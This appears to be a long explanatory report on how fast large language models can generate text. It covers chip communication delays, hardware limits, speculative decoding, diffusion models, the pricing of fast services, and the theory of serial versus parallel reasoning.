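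| Chips | Exchanging results | Reading weights | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 ms | 21.2 ms | 21.5 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 6.5 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 64 | 4.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 5.1 ms | 194 |
| 256 | 9.6 ms | 0.2 ms | 9.8 ms | 102 |
| 1,024 | 19.8 ms | under 0.1 ms | 19.9 ms | 50 |

With 1,024 chips, the model is hardly faster than with two. The last rows understate the speed, because an operator with that many chips would connect them in a branching tree, which needs fewer hops than a ring. But even for an operator who didn't care about cost, adding chips would at some point stop making the model faster.

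The answer also depends on the assumption that chips can't read weights while they wait for each other. Erdil points out that they could fetch some of the next layer's weights early and store them in the small, fast memory on the chip. A layer of a 70-billion-weight model takes up 1.75 gigabytes and an H100's on-chip memory holds about 50 megabytes, so 35 chips could hold a whole layer between them. If reading then overlapped completely with the exchanges, only the slower of the two would determine the time per token. By the simple formula, 35 chips would take about 3.1 milliseconds per token, or roughly 320 tokens a second.

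### Which improvements help most

Faster links between chips help more than faster memory. If a hop between chips took a tenth of a microsecond instead of one, the best number of chips would rise to about 120, and the model would write about 1,000 tokens a second, a little over four times as many as before. Memory with ten times the bandwidth would raise the speed only to about 610 tokens a second. With both improvements, each token would take a tenth of the time, and the model would write about 2,350 tokens a second on 26 chips.

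Physical limits would allow faster hops between chips. The chips in a server rack are within a few metres of each other, and a signal crosses that distance in about ten nanoseconds. Nearly all of the microsecond per hop therefore comes from switches, software and the protocols chips use to exchange data.

The time per token also depends on the model's shape. For large models the term −2a is small, so the shortest time is roughly 3 × a^(2/3) × M^(1/3). Doubling the number of layers doubles both a and M, which doubles the time per token. Doubling the width of every layer makes the model four times as large but increases only M, so the time rises by a factor of about 1.6. So a wide, shallow model can produce tokens faster than a narrow, deep one with the same number of weights, although it may not perform as well.

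Developers can also run the two halves of a layer in parallel. In some of Google's PaLM models, the comparison with earlier tokens and the expanding and shrinking step both start from the same input, so neither needs the other's result. This can cut the all-reduces per layer from four to two. In the worked example, it would raise the best speed from 235 to about 360 tokens a second.

Larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones. Erdil assumes that the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the number of weights, which is roughly true of one well-known family of models. Under this assumption, the time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with a hundred times as many weights takes ten times as long per token on the same type of hardware.

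This rule fits the evidence Erdil collected quite well. In 2022, Pope and his colleagues at Google reported best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Given the smallest model's time, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Those models ran on Google's own chips, which suggests that the rule doesn't depend on the details of Nvidia's chips. The rule applies only to dense models, which use all of their weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model can grow by adding experts without reading many more weights per token, as long as the batch is small.

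Under the square-root rule, AI systems that improve by getting bigger also get slower on the same hardware. If a more capable successor had the same design but needed a hundred times as many weights, its hardware would have to be about ten times faster to match its predecessor's speed.

### Delays that the simple formula leaves out

The figure of 235 tokens a second comes from Erdil's simple model, which assumes short texts, links that can carry any amount of data, and operations that start instantly. His full model drops these assumptions. It accounts for the key-value cache, handles mixture-of-experts models, and assumes that chips reach only 75 per cent of their advertised memory bandwidth. It takes all-reduce delays from the code of Nvidia's communication software.

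The fixed delays are very large. Starting a multiplication on an H100 takes about 4 microseconds, and starting an all-reduce takes 6.8, however little data there is. A 70-billion-weight model does 320 of each per token, so it spends 3.5 milliseconds per token just starting them. That alone would limit it to about 290 tokens a second, even with infinitely fast memory and instant hops. An all-reduce that involves chips in two servers takes another 10 microseconds.

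The full model gives a top speed of 189 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B on 24 H100s. That figure assumes one-byte weights and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check. The simple formula gives a top speed of about 310 with one-byte weights, even without speculative decoding.

The links between chips can carry only so much data at a time, which adds a further delay that grows with the number of customers served at once. Doubling the batch doubles the number of partial sums the chips must exchange. For a model 10,000 numbers wide with 100 answers per chip, Erdil calculates that this can add 16 microseconds to every all-reduce within an eight-chip server. An operator who wants a faster model therefore has to serve fewer people at once.

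The exchanges take up much of the time on real systems. When Nvidia ran Google's Gemma 2 on eight H100s, all-reduces took about 23 per cent of the decoding time. Meta's *Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) puts their share at up to 30 per cent of the total delay.

Both shares are for systems with relatively few chips, where reading weights still takes longer than exchanging results. In Erdil's simple model, exchanging results takes 18 per cent of the time on eight chips and 62 per cent on 26 chips.

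Engineers can avoid the growth with √N by changing how the chips exchange results. In one of Meta's methods, each chip reads the partial sums directly from the other chips' memory and adds them itself. The delay then stays about the same regardless of the number of chips, instead of growing in proportion to it. But the amount of data exchanged grows with the square of the number of chips, so the method suits only small messages, such as those produced when decoding for a few customers. *LLM Inference Beyond a Single Node* (2025) reports a similar gain across several servers, where a new all-reduce for small messages made Llama 3.1 405B run up to 1.92 times faster.

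If every all-reduce took two microseconds regardless of the number of chips, the 320 in the worked example would take 0.64 milliseconds. Adding chips would then always speed up the model, but by less each time, and it could never exceed about 1,560 tokens a second.

Models on newer hardware still run much slower than memory bandwidth would allow. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra High Interactivity on NVIDIA* considers a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which can together read 64 terabytes a second. GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model, needs to read only about 21 gigabytes of weights per token at four bits per weight, so the bandwidth would allow 3,047 tokens a second for a single customer. SemiAnalysis found that real systems are far slower, and attributes the gap to latency.

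### How fast the best hardware could go

Researchers at Nvidia built a model, Liminal, to estimate the highest speeds that present and near-future hardware could reach. For each operation in each layer of a network, Liminal divides the number of bytes to read by the machine's total bandwidth, and the number of calculations by its total computing speed. It then adds a fixed delay for each time the chips have to exchange results. The team compared its predictions with language models running on existing hardware and found an average error of 7.6 per cent.

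*Serving Intelligence*, a talk by Sankaralingam about this work, gives the following limits on the speed for one customer. The chips use HBM3, the type of memory in an H100, and are connected by a fast switch.

| Model | 8 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 381 tokens/s | 2,100 tokens/s |
| Llama 3 405B | 80 tokens/s | 780 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 522 tokens/s | 2,400 tokens/s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3,200 tokens/s | 5,000 tokens/s |

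The last two are mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 has more weights than Llama 3 405B but uses only a small part of them for each token, and it runs three times as fast on 128 chips.

These limits are much higher than Erdil's. In his full model, the 405-billion-weight Llama reaches at most 122 tokens a second, on 48 H100s with speculative decoding, and adding more chips would slow it down. The two analyses differ on how long an exchange takes. At 780 tokens a second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds. Reading one-byte weights takes about 0.8 milliseconds if each of the 128 chips reads 4 terabytes a second, which leaves half a millisecond for all the exchanges. Erdil's simple formula gives more than 10 milliseconds for the same exchanges, with four ring all-reduces in each of Llama 3 405B's 126 layers.

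Erdil's figures are closer to what an operator could get from H100s and standard software when he wrote. Sankaralingam's higher figures are for the same kind of memory with most of the delay between chips removed. They are a plausible target because that delay is mostly overhead, but reaching them would take engineering that ordinary servers lack.

The Nvidia team also varied the bandwidth and the exchange delay separately. Two to four times the bandwidth of HBM3 made models much faster, but the gains tapered off beyond that because exchanges took up most of the time. Shortening each exchange to less than 2.5 microseconds also helped considerably, especially on machines with very fast memory. With HBM3, 128 chips with slow exchanges were still faster than eight chips with fast ones. Splitting a model across many chips can therefore still speed it up, depending on whether the delay grows as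 chips are added, as in Erdil's rings, or stays fixed, as in Liminal.

Some designs avoid much of both delays by keeping the weights next to the circuits that use them. A wafer-scale chip is a whole disc of silicon with hundreds of thousands of processor cores and their memory, so most communication stays on the chip. SIGOPS's *Wafer-Scale AI Compute* describes a system, WaferLLM, that needs less than a millisecond per token. But memory on the processor takes up a lot of silicon, which limits its capacity, and the Nvidia team found that designs relying on it alone could not serve some large models with long texts.

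*RPU* (2026) proposes a compromise, a machine made of many small chips with memory stacks that hold less data. By Pope's rule, a smaller memory with the same bandwidth shortens each step. The design also lets the chips read weights, calculate and communicate independently of one another. In simulations with Llama 3 405B, it answered up to 45 times faster than an H100 system of equal power, but nobody has yet shown such a gain on a working chip.

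The Nvidia team expected that denser memory stacked in three dimensions, or holding the weights entirely on the chips, would allow 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second even after 128,000 tokens of text. They thought that going beyond 10,000 tokens a second would take new algorithms as well as better hardware. Sankaralingam was somewhat more optimistic in a talk, saying that established technology can easily reach 5,000 tokens a second and that new algorithms are needed only for speeds of 50,000 to 100,000.

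The number of exchanges limits how much hardware alone can speed up a model. At 10,000 tokens a second, a model has 100 microseconds per token. If it needs 320 exchanges, each can last at most 0.3 microseconds, even if reading weights and multiplying take no time. At 50,000 tokens a second, the limit falls to about 60 nanoseconds. Some parts of a machine can communicate that quickly, but a model spread over a hundred chips would need every exchange to be that fast. The alternative is to change the model so that it has fewer layers, reads less for each token, or produces several tokens in one pass.

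## How fast models ran in 2026, and what speed costs

In 2026, the fastest large language model services generated text more than ten times as fast as ordinary ones. On 13 August, OpenAI began offering a few customers its GPT-5.6 Sol model in a new Ultrafast mode. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives the speed as up to 750 tokens a second, or up to 14 times that of the Standard service, which implies about 54 tokens a second for Standard. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't explain how often requests reach these maximums.

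By 1 October, OpenAI also offered the mode for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), an article on Nvidia's blog, gives its speed only as a ratio of up to eight times Astra's Standard speed. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI services, measured Standard Astra at 54 tokens a second and later at 71. Eight times those speeds is about 430 to 570 tokens a second.

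Many of the other figures in the table come from the weblog of Willison (2026), a software developer who has tested several of the fast services. VentureBeat (2026) reported the speed of Kimi K2.6, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) gives the standard speed of Claude Opus 4.6. The figures for Mercury 2 and GPT-OSS-120B are medians from Artificial Analysis, reported in MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026).

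| Model | Date | Tokens per second in one answer | Who measured or stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Diffusion | May 2025 | 857 | Willison, own test |
| SWE-1.5 on Cerebras chips | October 2025 | up to 950 | Windsurf, its developer |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | February 2026 | 68 | Edwards, without naming a tester |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | February 2026 | 17,000 | Taalas |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras chips | February 2026 | over 1,200 | OpenAI |
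| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | May 2026 | 981 | Artificial Analysis |
| Mercury 2 | June 2026 | 1,075 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-OSS-120B | June 2026 | 358 | Artificial Analysis |
| DiffusionGemma | June 2026 | about 550 | Willison, own test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast on Cerebras chips | August 2026 | up to 750 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard | October 2026 | 71 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast on Nvidia chips | October 2026 | up to about 570 | Nvidia's ratio times the Standard speed |

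Apart from the Taalas chip, which runs a small model, the top speeds are no higher than those of 2024. In October 2024, Cerebras was running a Llama model with 70 billion weights at about 2,000 tokens a second. It has since run larger models, with 123 billion weights in February 2025, 480 billion that August and a trillion in May 2026. The last two are mixture-of-experts models that use only 35 and 32 billion weights for each token. They need far more memory than the Llama model but less arithmetic per token.

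Some of the speed in the table comes from shrinking the model. OpenAI described Codex-Spark as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. When Willison asked both to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the small model quickly produced an orange duck fused with the frame, while the full model took longer and drew a much better pelican. One drawing from each is weak evidence, but it suggests that the smaller model sacrifices some quality for speed.

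### Weights spread across wafers

Cerebras gets its speed from wafer-scale chips, which keep the weights beside the circuits that use them. Each chip is about the size of a dinner plate and has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, almost 900 times as much as an H100 has. According to Cerebras's own account, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), the weights stay in place while tokens flow through layers on one wafer after another.

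The trillion weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each, so they need at least 12 wafers, and Cerebras uses about 20. Each wafer holds different layers. Splitting a model this way saves no time on ordinary chips, but a wafer reads its share of the weights so fast that the wait hardly matters. At 981 tokens a second, a token takes about a millisecond, or 50 microseconds per wafer if each pass through the model yields one token.

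Each mixture-of-experts layer in Kimi K2.6 has 384 experts, and each token uses eight of them plus one that all tokens share. Cerebras puts all of a layer's experts on the same wafer, so a token can reach any of them without crossing a slower link between chips.

The machine can also serve many people at once, because while one customer's token is in the tenth layer, another's can be in the ninth. James Wang, Cerebras's director of product marketing, compared this to a queue for bagels that moves so fast nobody notices the other customers.

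The drawback of this design is the amount of silicon it needs. One wafer has 57 times the area of an H100, so 20 wafers use as much silicon as 1,140 H100s, although seven H100s have enough memory to hold the same weights. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the wafers serve many customers, but the operator needs all 20 to serve even one customer. Wang told VentureBeat that Cerebras could not offer six other large models at the same time. It kept Kimi K2.6 off its public service, where a single user could take over the whole cluster.

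### Weights fixed in the circuit

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, built a chip that can run only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The chip produces a token every 59 microseconds.

An ordinary chip would need far more memory bandwidth to match this speed. Taalas stores the model's eight billion weights in a mixture of three and six bits, so they take up between 3 and 6 gigabytes. Reading them all 17,000 times a second would take 15 to 31 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. An H100 also takes about 4 microseconds to start each multiplication. With four multiplications in each of the model's 32 layers, those delays alone add up to half a millisecond per token, almost nine times the Taalas chip's total time per token.

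The drawback is that each new model needs a new chip. The Llama model was already 19 months old when Taalas announced its product, and Willison presumed the company needs a long lead time for each new model. If better models kept coming out every few months, a hard-wired model could be out of date before its chip shipped. Storing weights in so few bits can also make answers worse, and Taalas planned to use four bits in its next generation.

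Kimi K2.6 has 125 times as many weights as the Llama model, so a hard-wired version would probably need many chips and would again lose time sending signals between them.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding can speed up a model without new hardware. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". The draft model quickly writes four more tokens, one at a time: "Paris", a full stop, "It" and "lies". The large model then runs all four through its layers together, just as it processes a question, and computes which token it would have chosen at each position. Its choices match the first three tokens, but its fourth choice is "has" instead of "lies". The program keeps the three matching tokens, replaces "lies" with "has", and starts another round. One pass of the large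 model has produced four tokens instead of one, and they are the same four it would have written alone.

Checking the guesses takes little longer than an ordinary pass, because the hardware reads the weights once for all of them, as it does for the answers in a batch.

If the draft model guesses k tokens and each guess is right with probability a, independently of the others, then

average tokens per large-model pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

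With four guesses that are each right 70 per cent of the time, this gives 2.8 tokens per pass. If each guess takes a tenth as long as a pass of the large model, a round lasts 1.4 times as long as one pass, and the model writes twice as fast. Longer drafts don't necessarily help. Eight guesses would raise the average to 3.2 tokens but make each round last 1.8 times as long as one pass, so the model would write only 1.8 times as fast.

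Erdil likewise estimates that the method can double a large model's speed without raising its cost or lowering its quality. The gain is larger when the text is more predictable, so routine code should benefit more than an unusual argument. The gain shrinks when an operator serves so many customers at once that the multiplying circuits are already busy.

A better draft model guesses correctly more often. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that the company had GPT-5.6 Sol run hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model, and that the resulting changes raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 per cent.

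### Diffusion

Diffusion models don't have to write their tokens in order. According to a comment quoted by Willison, developers train the network to fill in missing tokens, starting with texts that lack 15 per cent of them and continuing until it can work from a completely blank text.

To write an answer, the program gives the network a row of blanks, and the network predicts every token at once. Most of this first attempt is gibberish. The program keeps about a tenth of the tokens, blanks out the rest and runs the network again, now with some fixed tokens to work from. Repeating this completes a 500-token answer in ten passes instead of 500, but each pass takes much more arithmetic because it covers the whole answer.

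The method chooses the tokens in each pass independently of one another, so they may not fit together. If a sentence could equally well mention New York or Los Angeles, the network might pick "New" for one blank and "Angeles" for the next. Keeping fewer tokens per pass reduces these errors but requires more passes.

The speeds are high, but other methods reach them too. Inception claims that its Mercury 2 model generates 1,009 tokens a second on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Artificial Analysis's measurement was about 655 when AI := Driven (2026) reported on the model, and 1,075 in June. Google advertised Gemini Diffusion as five times faster than Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and about as good, but Flash-Lite was one of Google's cheapest models. Google announced nothing further until it released DiffusionGemma a year later.

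### What customers pay for speed

Faster serving usually takes more hardware per token, so the same chips can run a few fast minds or many slow ones. By the simple formula in the previous section, 26 H100s can run a 70-billion-weight model as one copy writing 235 tokens a second. Split into 13 pairs, they can run 13 copies at 47 tokens a second each, for a total of 611. The single copy writes an answer five times as fast, but total output is less than half as much.

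Companies charge accordingly. The table compares fast services with the standard service for the same model. The Kimi and Claude prices come from Willison. The speed of GPT-5.6 Sol's Fast mode comes from OpenAI's *Fast mode*, and the GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra prices come from OpenAI's late-2026 price list, *Flagship models*.

| Fast service | Speed, compared with standard | Price per million output tokens, standard | Price per million output tokens, fast |
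|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Turbo, August 2025 | 4 times | $2.50 | $5, then $10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode, February 2026 | 2.5 times | $25 | $150 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Fast, July 2026 | up to 2.5 times | $20 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, October 2026 | up to 8 times | $50 | $300 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast | not stated | $40 | $120, then $240 from March 2027 |

Under Steinhardt's rule, which ignores delays between chips, running a model 8 times as fast would cost 2.8 times as much per token, and running it 2.5 times as fast would cost 1.6 times as much. The actual price increases for GPT-6 Astra and Claude are much larger, as one would expect if those delays offset part of the gain.

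Prices are only a rough guide to costs. OpenAI plans to double the Ultrafast price for GPT-6.2 Astra without changing the model, and Anthropic briefly sold Claude's fast mode at half price. Wang said Cerebras's prices were generally in the middle to upper range for services that run on ordinary AI chips, but the company published no price for Kimi K2.6.

The price difference is larger per hour than per token. Standard GPT-6 Astra writes 71 tokens a second, or about 256,000 an hour, which cost $12.78. Ultrafast is eight times as fast and costs six times as much per token, so an hour of it costs $613. For the same money, a customer could run 48 Standard copies for an hour and get six times as many tokens. Ultrafast is worth its price only if the work has to be done in sequence or the answer is urgent.

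Customers who can wait pay less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists its Batch and Flex services at half the Standard rate, so a million output tokens from the same model can cost from $25 to $300. Buyers can also trade quality for speed. OpenAI charges $60 per million output tokens for its less expensive GPT-6.1 Sol in Ultrafast mode, slightly more than for GPT-6 Astra at Standard speed.

### How 750 tokens a second compares with a person

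At the earlier rate of about 20 words per 50 tokens, 750 tokens a second is 300 words a second. That is 300 times as fast as a quick typist and 75 times as fast as people read, assuming they read four words a second. According to Erdil, the industry once treated 10 tokens a second as human reading speed, which gives the same ratio of 75. At this speed, a model could write a 90,000-word novel in five minutes.

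These multiples cover only the time spent writing, and much of what a model writes may be reasoning rather than the answer. If it produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, the answer's 200 words take 14 seconds to arrive, which is only 14 times as fast as the typist. Reading the question takes time too. In a test of Kimi K2.6 with a 10,000-token question, Cerebras took 5.6 seconds to read it, reason and write 500 tokens. At the model's measured speed, writing the 500 tokens accounts for only half a second of that.

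Comparing a model with a typist can understate the model's speed advantage on work that takes more thought. A person who spends an eight-hour day on a 2,000-word report needs only about 33 minutes to type it. If a model could write an equally good report with 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it would finish in 73 seconds, almost 400 times as fast as the person. This assumes that the report needs nothing from outside the model. Er reports that Ultrafast was 5.6 times as fast as Standard on a set of office tasks that Cerebras ran itself, although Ultrafast's maximum token rate was 14 times as high.

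### How much room is left

Ordinary services run far below the limits that the Nvidia team calculated with Liminal. The team's limit for GPT-OSS-120B on eight chips is 3,200 tokens a second, about nine times the median of 358 in the table. The fastest services come much closer. Cerebras runs a 70-billion-weight Llama at 2,000 tokens a second, almost the team's limit of 2,100 for 128 chips. It runs Kimi K2.6 at 981, about 40 per cent of the limit for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that uses a similar number of weights per token. The Cerebras comparisons are rough because the limits assume separate memory chips, which the company's wafers don't have.

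If Sankaralingam is right that established technology can reach 5,000 tokens a second, a model like GPT-5.6 Sol could run at almost seven times its Ultrafast speed and about 90 times its Standard speed.

The Taalas chip has passed the 10,000 tokens a second that the Nvidia team thought would require new algorithms, but with a much smaller model than those they studied. It still runs far more slowly than transistors can switch. If its clock rate were 1 GHz, it would take about 1,800 clock cycles to run each layer of the model. The dedicated machine that the engineer imagined under Erdil's post would take about ten cycles per layer.

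## Reasoning that has to be done in sequence

A company that can't make its model faster can still run more copies of it. This raises throughput, but it shortens the wait for a single answer only if the copies can divide the problem among them.

Adding a million numbers takes only 20 rounds if enough processors share the work, but simulating three bodies under gravity seems to require finishing each step before starting the next. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku puzzles. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many of the blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on the others. A batch of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra people speed up only the easy batch.

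A small change can turn a problem with a shortcut into one that has to be solved step by step. On a web page that accompanies the paper, Liu and colleagues describe a ball bouncing around in a box. A formula gives its position at any later time without tracing each bounce. With five balls, each collision depends on the ones before it, so the calculation has to go through them in order.

### How computer scientists classify these problems

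Complexity classes group problems by how much time or hardware they need as the input grows. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size N, such as N² or N³. The class NC contains the problems in P that parallelise well, which means that the number of rounds grows only as a fixed power of log N if the number of processors grows as a fixed power of N. When N is a million, log N is about 20 in base 2, so a method that needs (log N)² rounds takes about 400.

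The P-complete problems are the ones in P that seem hardest to parallelise. A computer can easily translate any problem in P into any P-complete problem, so a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would work for everything in P. The standard example is finding the output of a circuit of logic gates, where each gate needs the results of earlier gates. Predicting how colliding balls will move is also hard to parallelise, because suitably placed balls can act as logic gates.

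Most computer scientists believe that no P-complete problem is in NC, but nobody has proved it. Liu and colleagues, whose argument depends on this claim, call it "a belief, not a theorem". If it is true, no practical number of processors could always cut a million sequential steps to a few hundred rounds, but that wouldn't rule out cutting them to a thousand, which would still be useful.

With unlimited hardware, a machine could avoid the sequential steps by looking up the answer in a table of every possible case. But a problem with only 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ cases, far too many to store.

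A smaller class, TC0, contains the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however large the input. Each gate can take any number of inputs and turns on if most of them are on. Such circuits can add a whole list of numbers in a fixed number of rounds, whereas the 20-round method adds only two numbers at a time.

### What a forward pass can and can't do

Most language models are transformers, which run every token through the same number of layers however hard the question is. Theorists have proved that a transformer that answers without first writing out any reasoning can solve only problems in TC0.

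Written reasoning, or a chain of thought, removes this limit because each new token goes back in at the first layer. A 500-token chain in an 80-layer model requires 40,000 layer computations in sequence. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning steps for an input of length N | What a transformer can solve |
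|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log N | Slightly more at most, but probably not whether one-way streets connect two places |
| About N | Also any task of reading symbols in order while tracking which of a fixed set of states a system is in |
| A fixed power of N | Exactly the problems in P |

The last two rows assume an idealised form of attention (the comparison with earlier tokens) and a slightly modified network. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly proves that T reasoning steps are enough to compute the output of any circuit with T gates. In its experiments, reasoning greatly improved accuracy on circuit problems and other tasks that are hard to parallelise, especially for models with few layers.

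These proofs concern what a network could compute with the right weights, and training may not find those weights. They also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they can make a real model look weaker than it is. Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and a model has to say where each cup ends up. This task is probably outside TC0, but a machine can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which handles a million swaps in 20 rounds. An 80-layer model has enough layers for that in principle. There is no such shortcut for colliding balls, so if each collision took one layer, the model would run out of layers after 80 collisions.

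### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. They call this the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. The problems include reasoning, decision-making and predicting systems that change over time.

The paper's main formal result is about diffusion models, which improve a whole answer over several passes. If such a model's network is limited to TC0, then any problem the model can solve with high probability is also in TC0, even if the model makes infinitely many passes.

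The proof relies on an earlier finding that after T passes, the error between a diffusion model's output distribution and its final distribution is at most roughly D/T, where D measures how many independent ways the output can vary. The model therefore needs only about D/ε passes to get the error below a tolerance ε. If D and ε are fixed, the number of passes is fixed too, and since each pass has a fixed depth, so does the whole computation. Running many copies and taking a majority vote then removes the randomness while keeping the computation in TC0.

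The theorem does not settle what fast text models such as Mercury 2 can do, because it doesn't apply when D grows with the problem, as it may when answers get longer. But a diffusion model that writes 500 tokens in ten sequential passes gets part of its speed from doing less serial computation, which could hurt it on problems that need more. Liu and colleagues report that on Sudoku, standard diffusion tends to produce plausible grids that break the rules, while versions that fill in the most certain cells first solve the puzzles reliably.

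The paper also proves that in some specially constructed decision problems, even an approximately optimal strategy requires serial computation. The rest of its evidence comes from other researchers' experiments. In a simulation of a walking humanoid, a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, although the wider network had over a hundred times as many weights. In the board game Hex, programs played better when they searched more moves ahead, regardless of how much they had been trained. Aggarwal and Welleck found that on four sets of maths problems, one long chain of reasoning did better than a vote among shorter chains with the same total number of tokens.

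This is good evidence that more depth helps current systems, but it doesn't show that the tasks are inherently serial. Game programs, for example, can search different branches of a tree in parallel. Liu and colleagues argue that mathematics is inherently serial because a school maths problem resembles a circuit, with each calculation using earlier results. That makes the general problem hard to parallelise, but a particular exam question may have only five or ten dependent steps.

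### Ways around a long chain

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem can require sequential steps in its hardest cases and still have parallel methods for most of the cases people meet. An approximate answer may also be enough. Predicting the position of every particle in a room requires tracking their collisions, but an engineer usually wants only the temperature and pressure, which a much shorter calculation can give.

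Other theoretical limits have mattered less in practice than one might expect. Sandberg gives the example of 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method works in every case, yet engineers routinely use 3-SAT solvers to design circuits.

A mind also doesn't have to repeat a chain of reasoning if it remembers the result. If one copy of an AI spends ten hours proving a theorem, a million others can use the theorem immediately. Training stores many such results, so a model can answer in one pass some questions that took people years to work out. The first proof still takes ten hours, though, and research consists largely of finding results for the first time.

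### Parallel and sequential reasoning at equal compute

The simplest way to use many copies is to let each attempt the whole problem and then pick the best answer or the most common one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This works well when p is 10 per cent, but much less well when p is tiny. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once a model has solved the easy problems, solving each additional one often takes exponentially more parallel computation.

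In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) designed a task that makes this effect easy to measure. A model gets a list of connections between points and has to find which of two destinations is reachable from a starting point. The route passes through a series of junctions, each with a short path, a long path and a dead end. The researchers trained one small transformer to write only the shortest route and another to write a full search, including its wrong turns.

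The full-search model solved the task perfectly. The shortest-route model had to guess at each junction, with three choices at the first and four at each later one. Its chance of guessing the whole route correctly was 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)) for d junctions. For five junctions this is 1 in 768, so about 3,500 attempts would give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. A million attempts would give about a 72 per cent chance with ten junctions, but only about 0.1 per cent with 15. The length of a full search, however, grows only in proportion to the number of junctions.

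Three language models with 32 billion weights all needed about a thousand tokens of reasoning to do noticeably better than chance, and voting among several attempts helped only when the attempts were longer than that.

Finding a route is in the complexity class NC, so it parallelises well. The short attempts fail because they are independent. If the copies split up at each junction and told one another which points they had visited, they could find the route without exponentially many copies. A failed vote among isolated copies is therefore weak evidence that a cooperating team would fail.

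On ordinary exam questions, the results depend heavily on how long each chain can be. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) gave models the same number of tokens either as separate attempts or as a series in which each attempt built on the previous ones. The series did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. The table gives the scores for six attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each on a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

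| Model | AIME, in series | AIME, in parallel | GPQA, in series | GPQA, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.0% | 46.7% | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0% | 53.3% | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.7% | 30.0% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.7% | 30.0% | 80.3% | 68.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.3% | 43.3% | 74.8% | 73.7% |

The largest gap between the two methods is 14 problems out of 30. Part of it may come from the token limit, because no parallel attempt could solve a problem that takes 10,000 tokens. At 54 tokens a second, six full-length parallel attempts finish in 76 seconds, while the series takes more than seven and a half minutes.

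Once a chain of reasoning is long enough, parallel attempts often use extra tokens better than extending it further. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on mathematics, using 16,000 tokens per question in total. Parallel chains were about 22 per cent more accurate than a single chain extended by telling the model to wait and think more. In *ParaThinker* (2025), a single chain stopped improving beyond about 32,000 tokens. A model trained to write several chains and combine them kept improving, and was on average 2.0 to 4.3 per cent more accurate than majority voting.

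*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared chains of reasoning that the same model wrote for the same question. The shortest chains were up to 34.5 per cent more accurate than the longest. The extra thinking may not have caused the errors, since a model may write for longer after its reasoning has gone wrong.

On tasks that consist of carrying out many steps in a row, a single chain of reasoning still works better than parallel attempts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that majority voting improved a model only slightly on such tasks, and far less than using the same number of tokens for a chain of thought.

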